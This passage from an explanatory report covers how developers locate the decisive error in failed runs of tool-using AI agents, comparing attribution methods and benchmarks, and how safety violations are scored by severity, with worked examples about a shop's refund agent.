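Some runs have no decisive error in this sense, because no single correction would fix them. Suppose the refund agent misreads $40 as $14 and later sends the money to the wrong card. If a developer corrects only the amount and leaves the later steps unchanged, the money still goes to the wrong card, and if they correct only the card, the customer still gets too little.

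A failed run may not be the agent's fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed tool-use runs and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. A method that must always attribute the failure to one of the agent's steps would have been wrong about all 12.

### How often programs find the right step

DeFA first maps which steps use information from which earlier steps. It then picks out suspicious steps and traces them back to their sources and forward to their effects. Finally, a language model chooses the decisive error from the resulting shortlist.

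Deng and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks. Who&When contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, each labeled with the decisive step. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that it is small and covers few types of agent and task. Who&When Pro is much larger, with 12,326 failed runs, because its designers cause the failures themselves. They replay a successful run exactly up to some point and then inject an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep the run only if the error makes it fail, so they know where the decisive error is.

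These are the results with the model GLM-5.2, including those for a simpler method that gives the model the whole trace at once:

| | Who&When | Who&When Pro (300 text runs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact step, whole trace at once | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| Exact step, DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| Within three steps, DeFA | 71.7% | 95.3% |
| Responsible agent, DeFA | 72.3% | 85.4% |
| Type of error, DeFA | – | 41.0% |

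The injected errors are probably easier to find because each run was going well until the error. Natural failures can have several causes and may not come from a single step. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution is already nearly saturated on the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro. High scores on those runs are weak evidence that a program can diagnose a failure in the shop's own traces.

Long traces are another obstacle. On the longest traces in Who&When, which have 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. Over the whole benchmark, its shortlist included the right step in 83.2% of cases, but in about 30% of cases it shortlisted the right step and then chose another. Tracing how errors spread helped with that choice, as hiding those links from the model at the final stage reduced accuracy from 52.7% to 40.2%.

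Some older results look less impressive when compared with simple rules. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a program that looks for error messages, repeated steps and drift from the task. On 58 Who&When traces from hand-built systems, the program found the right step as often as GPT-4o did (17.2%) and the responsible agent more often (65.5% against 50.0%). On the other 126 traces, GPT-4o found the right step 30.2% of the time, but always choosing the first step would have been right 15.9% of the time. Naming the agent is easier than finding the step because one agent may take many steps, so a program can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

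People disagree about the cause too. The two readers in CUADebug named different steps in about one in seven failed runs, so no program could always match both.

Imperfect diagnoses can still help with repairs. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that rewrites an agent's instructions after studying its failures. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's own diagnoses. With so few tasks, a gap of 6 points could be due to chance, but all four combinations of model and starting instructions improved. *AgenTracer* also reports that feedback from a small model trained on replayed and deliberately damaged runs improved existing systems.

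None of this helps with failures that nobody has noticed. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that evaluation on Who&When Pro begins with a run already known to have failed. A tool evaluated this way could be applied to the shop's seven stable errors only after a check against ground truth had found them.

### Sorting failures by severity

A developer may find it equally hard to locate the cause of a badly worded reply and the cause of a refund to a thief, but the shop cares far more about the thief. Rabanser and colleagues measure safety with two scores. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule:

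S_comp = (tasks without a violation) / (all tasks)

The harm score covers only the tasks with violations. Each violation gets a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high, and each task counts by its worst violation, w. The score is

S_harm = 1 − (average of w over the tasks with violations)

The combined safety score subtracts the probability of a violation times its average severity:

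R_saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm)

The group keeps this score out of its overall reliability average, but the safety score is itself an average and can also hide rare disasters. Suppose two refund agents each handle 1,000 tasks:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations | 40 minor | 10 grave |
| Compliance | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Harm score | 0.75 | 0 |
| Combined safety score | 0.99 | 0.99 |

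The combined scores are equal because a grave violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. If a minor violation costs the shop $2 and a grave one $5,000, agent X's violations cost it $80 and agent Y's cost it $50,000.

The harm score can also fall when an agent improves. An agent with 40 minor and 10 grave violations scores 0.6. If the shop eliminates all the minor ones, the score drops to 0, even though the agent does less harm. Readers need both scores to see this, and a plain count of grave violations would be clearer.

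The weights depend on an LLM judge, GPT-4o, which rates each error from 0 to 10. The judge's instructions label scores of 6 to 8 as "high" severity and put exposing personal data in that range. But the formula treats scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium and gives them half weight, so a shop that adopted the method unchanged could underrate a leak of customers' addresses.

On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found far fewer violations among recent models, and most were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. However, each agent had only 130 runs (five on each of 26 tasks). Even if an agent committed no grave violation in any of them, the 3/n shortcut would put the upper limit on its rate of grave violations at about 2.3%, and repeated runs of the same task provide less information than 130 separate tasks would.

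### Matching the classification to the decision

The three ways of sorting lead to different actions, as two of the refund agent's possible failures illustrate:

| Decision | The agent refuses all returns of sale items | The agent pays a thief once in 10,000 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which test to use (by class) | Ground truth, because the result is stable and breaks no rule | An invariant on every live run, because ten repetitions would almost never show the fault |
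| What to repair (by cause) | Find out whether the policy was missing, outdated or misread | Block the payment tool until an identity check succeeds |
| Whether to deploy (by severity) | Possible if staff handle sale items for now | Only once the block is in place |

The shop would choose badly if it used only one scheme. Ranking failures by frequency alone would make the sale-items error look far worse than the payment to the thief, but if the shop ranked them by severity alone, it might never fix the sale-items error, which turns away customers every day. The shop can also block unverified refunds before it knows what caused the payment to the thief, which may stay unknown for months.

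Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live use. Agents X and Y would both pass a minimum of 0.99 on the combined safety score. The shop should therefore set a separate limit on grave violations, and test enough runs to have a real chance of seeing one.
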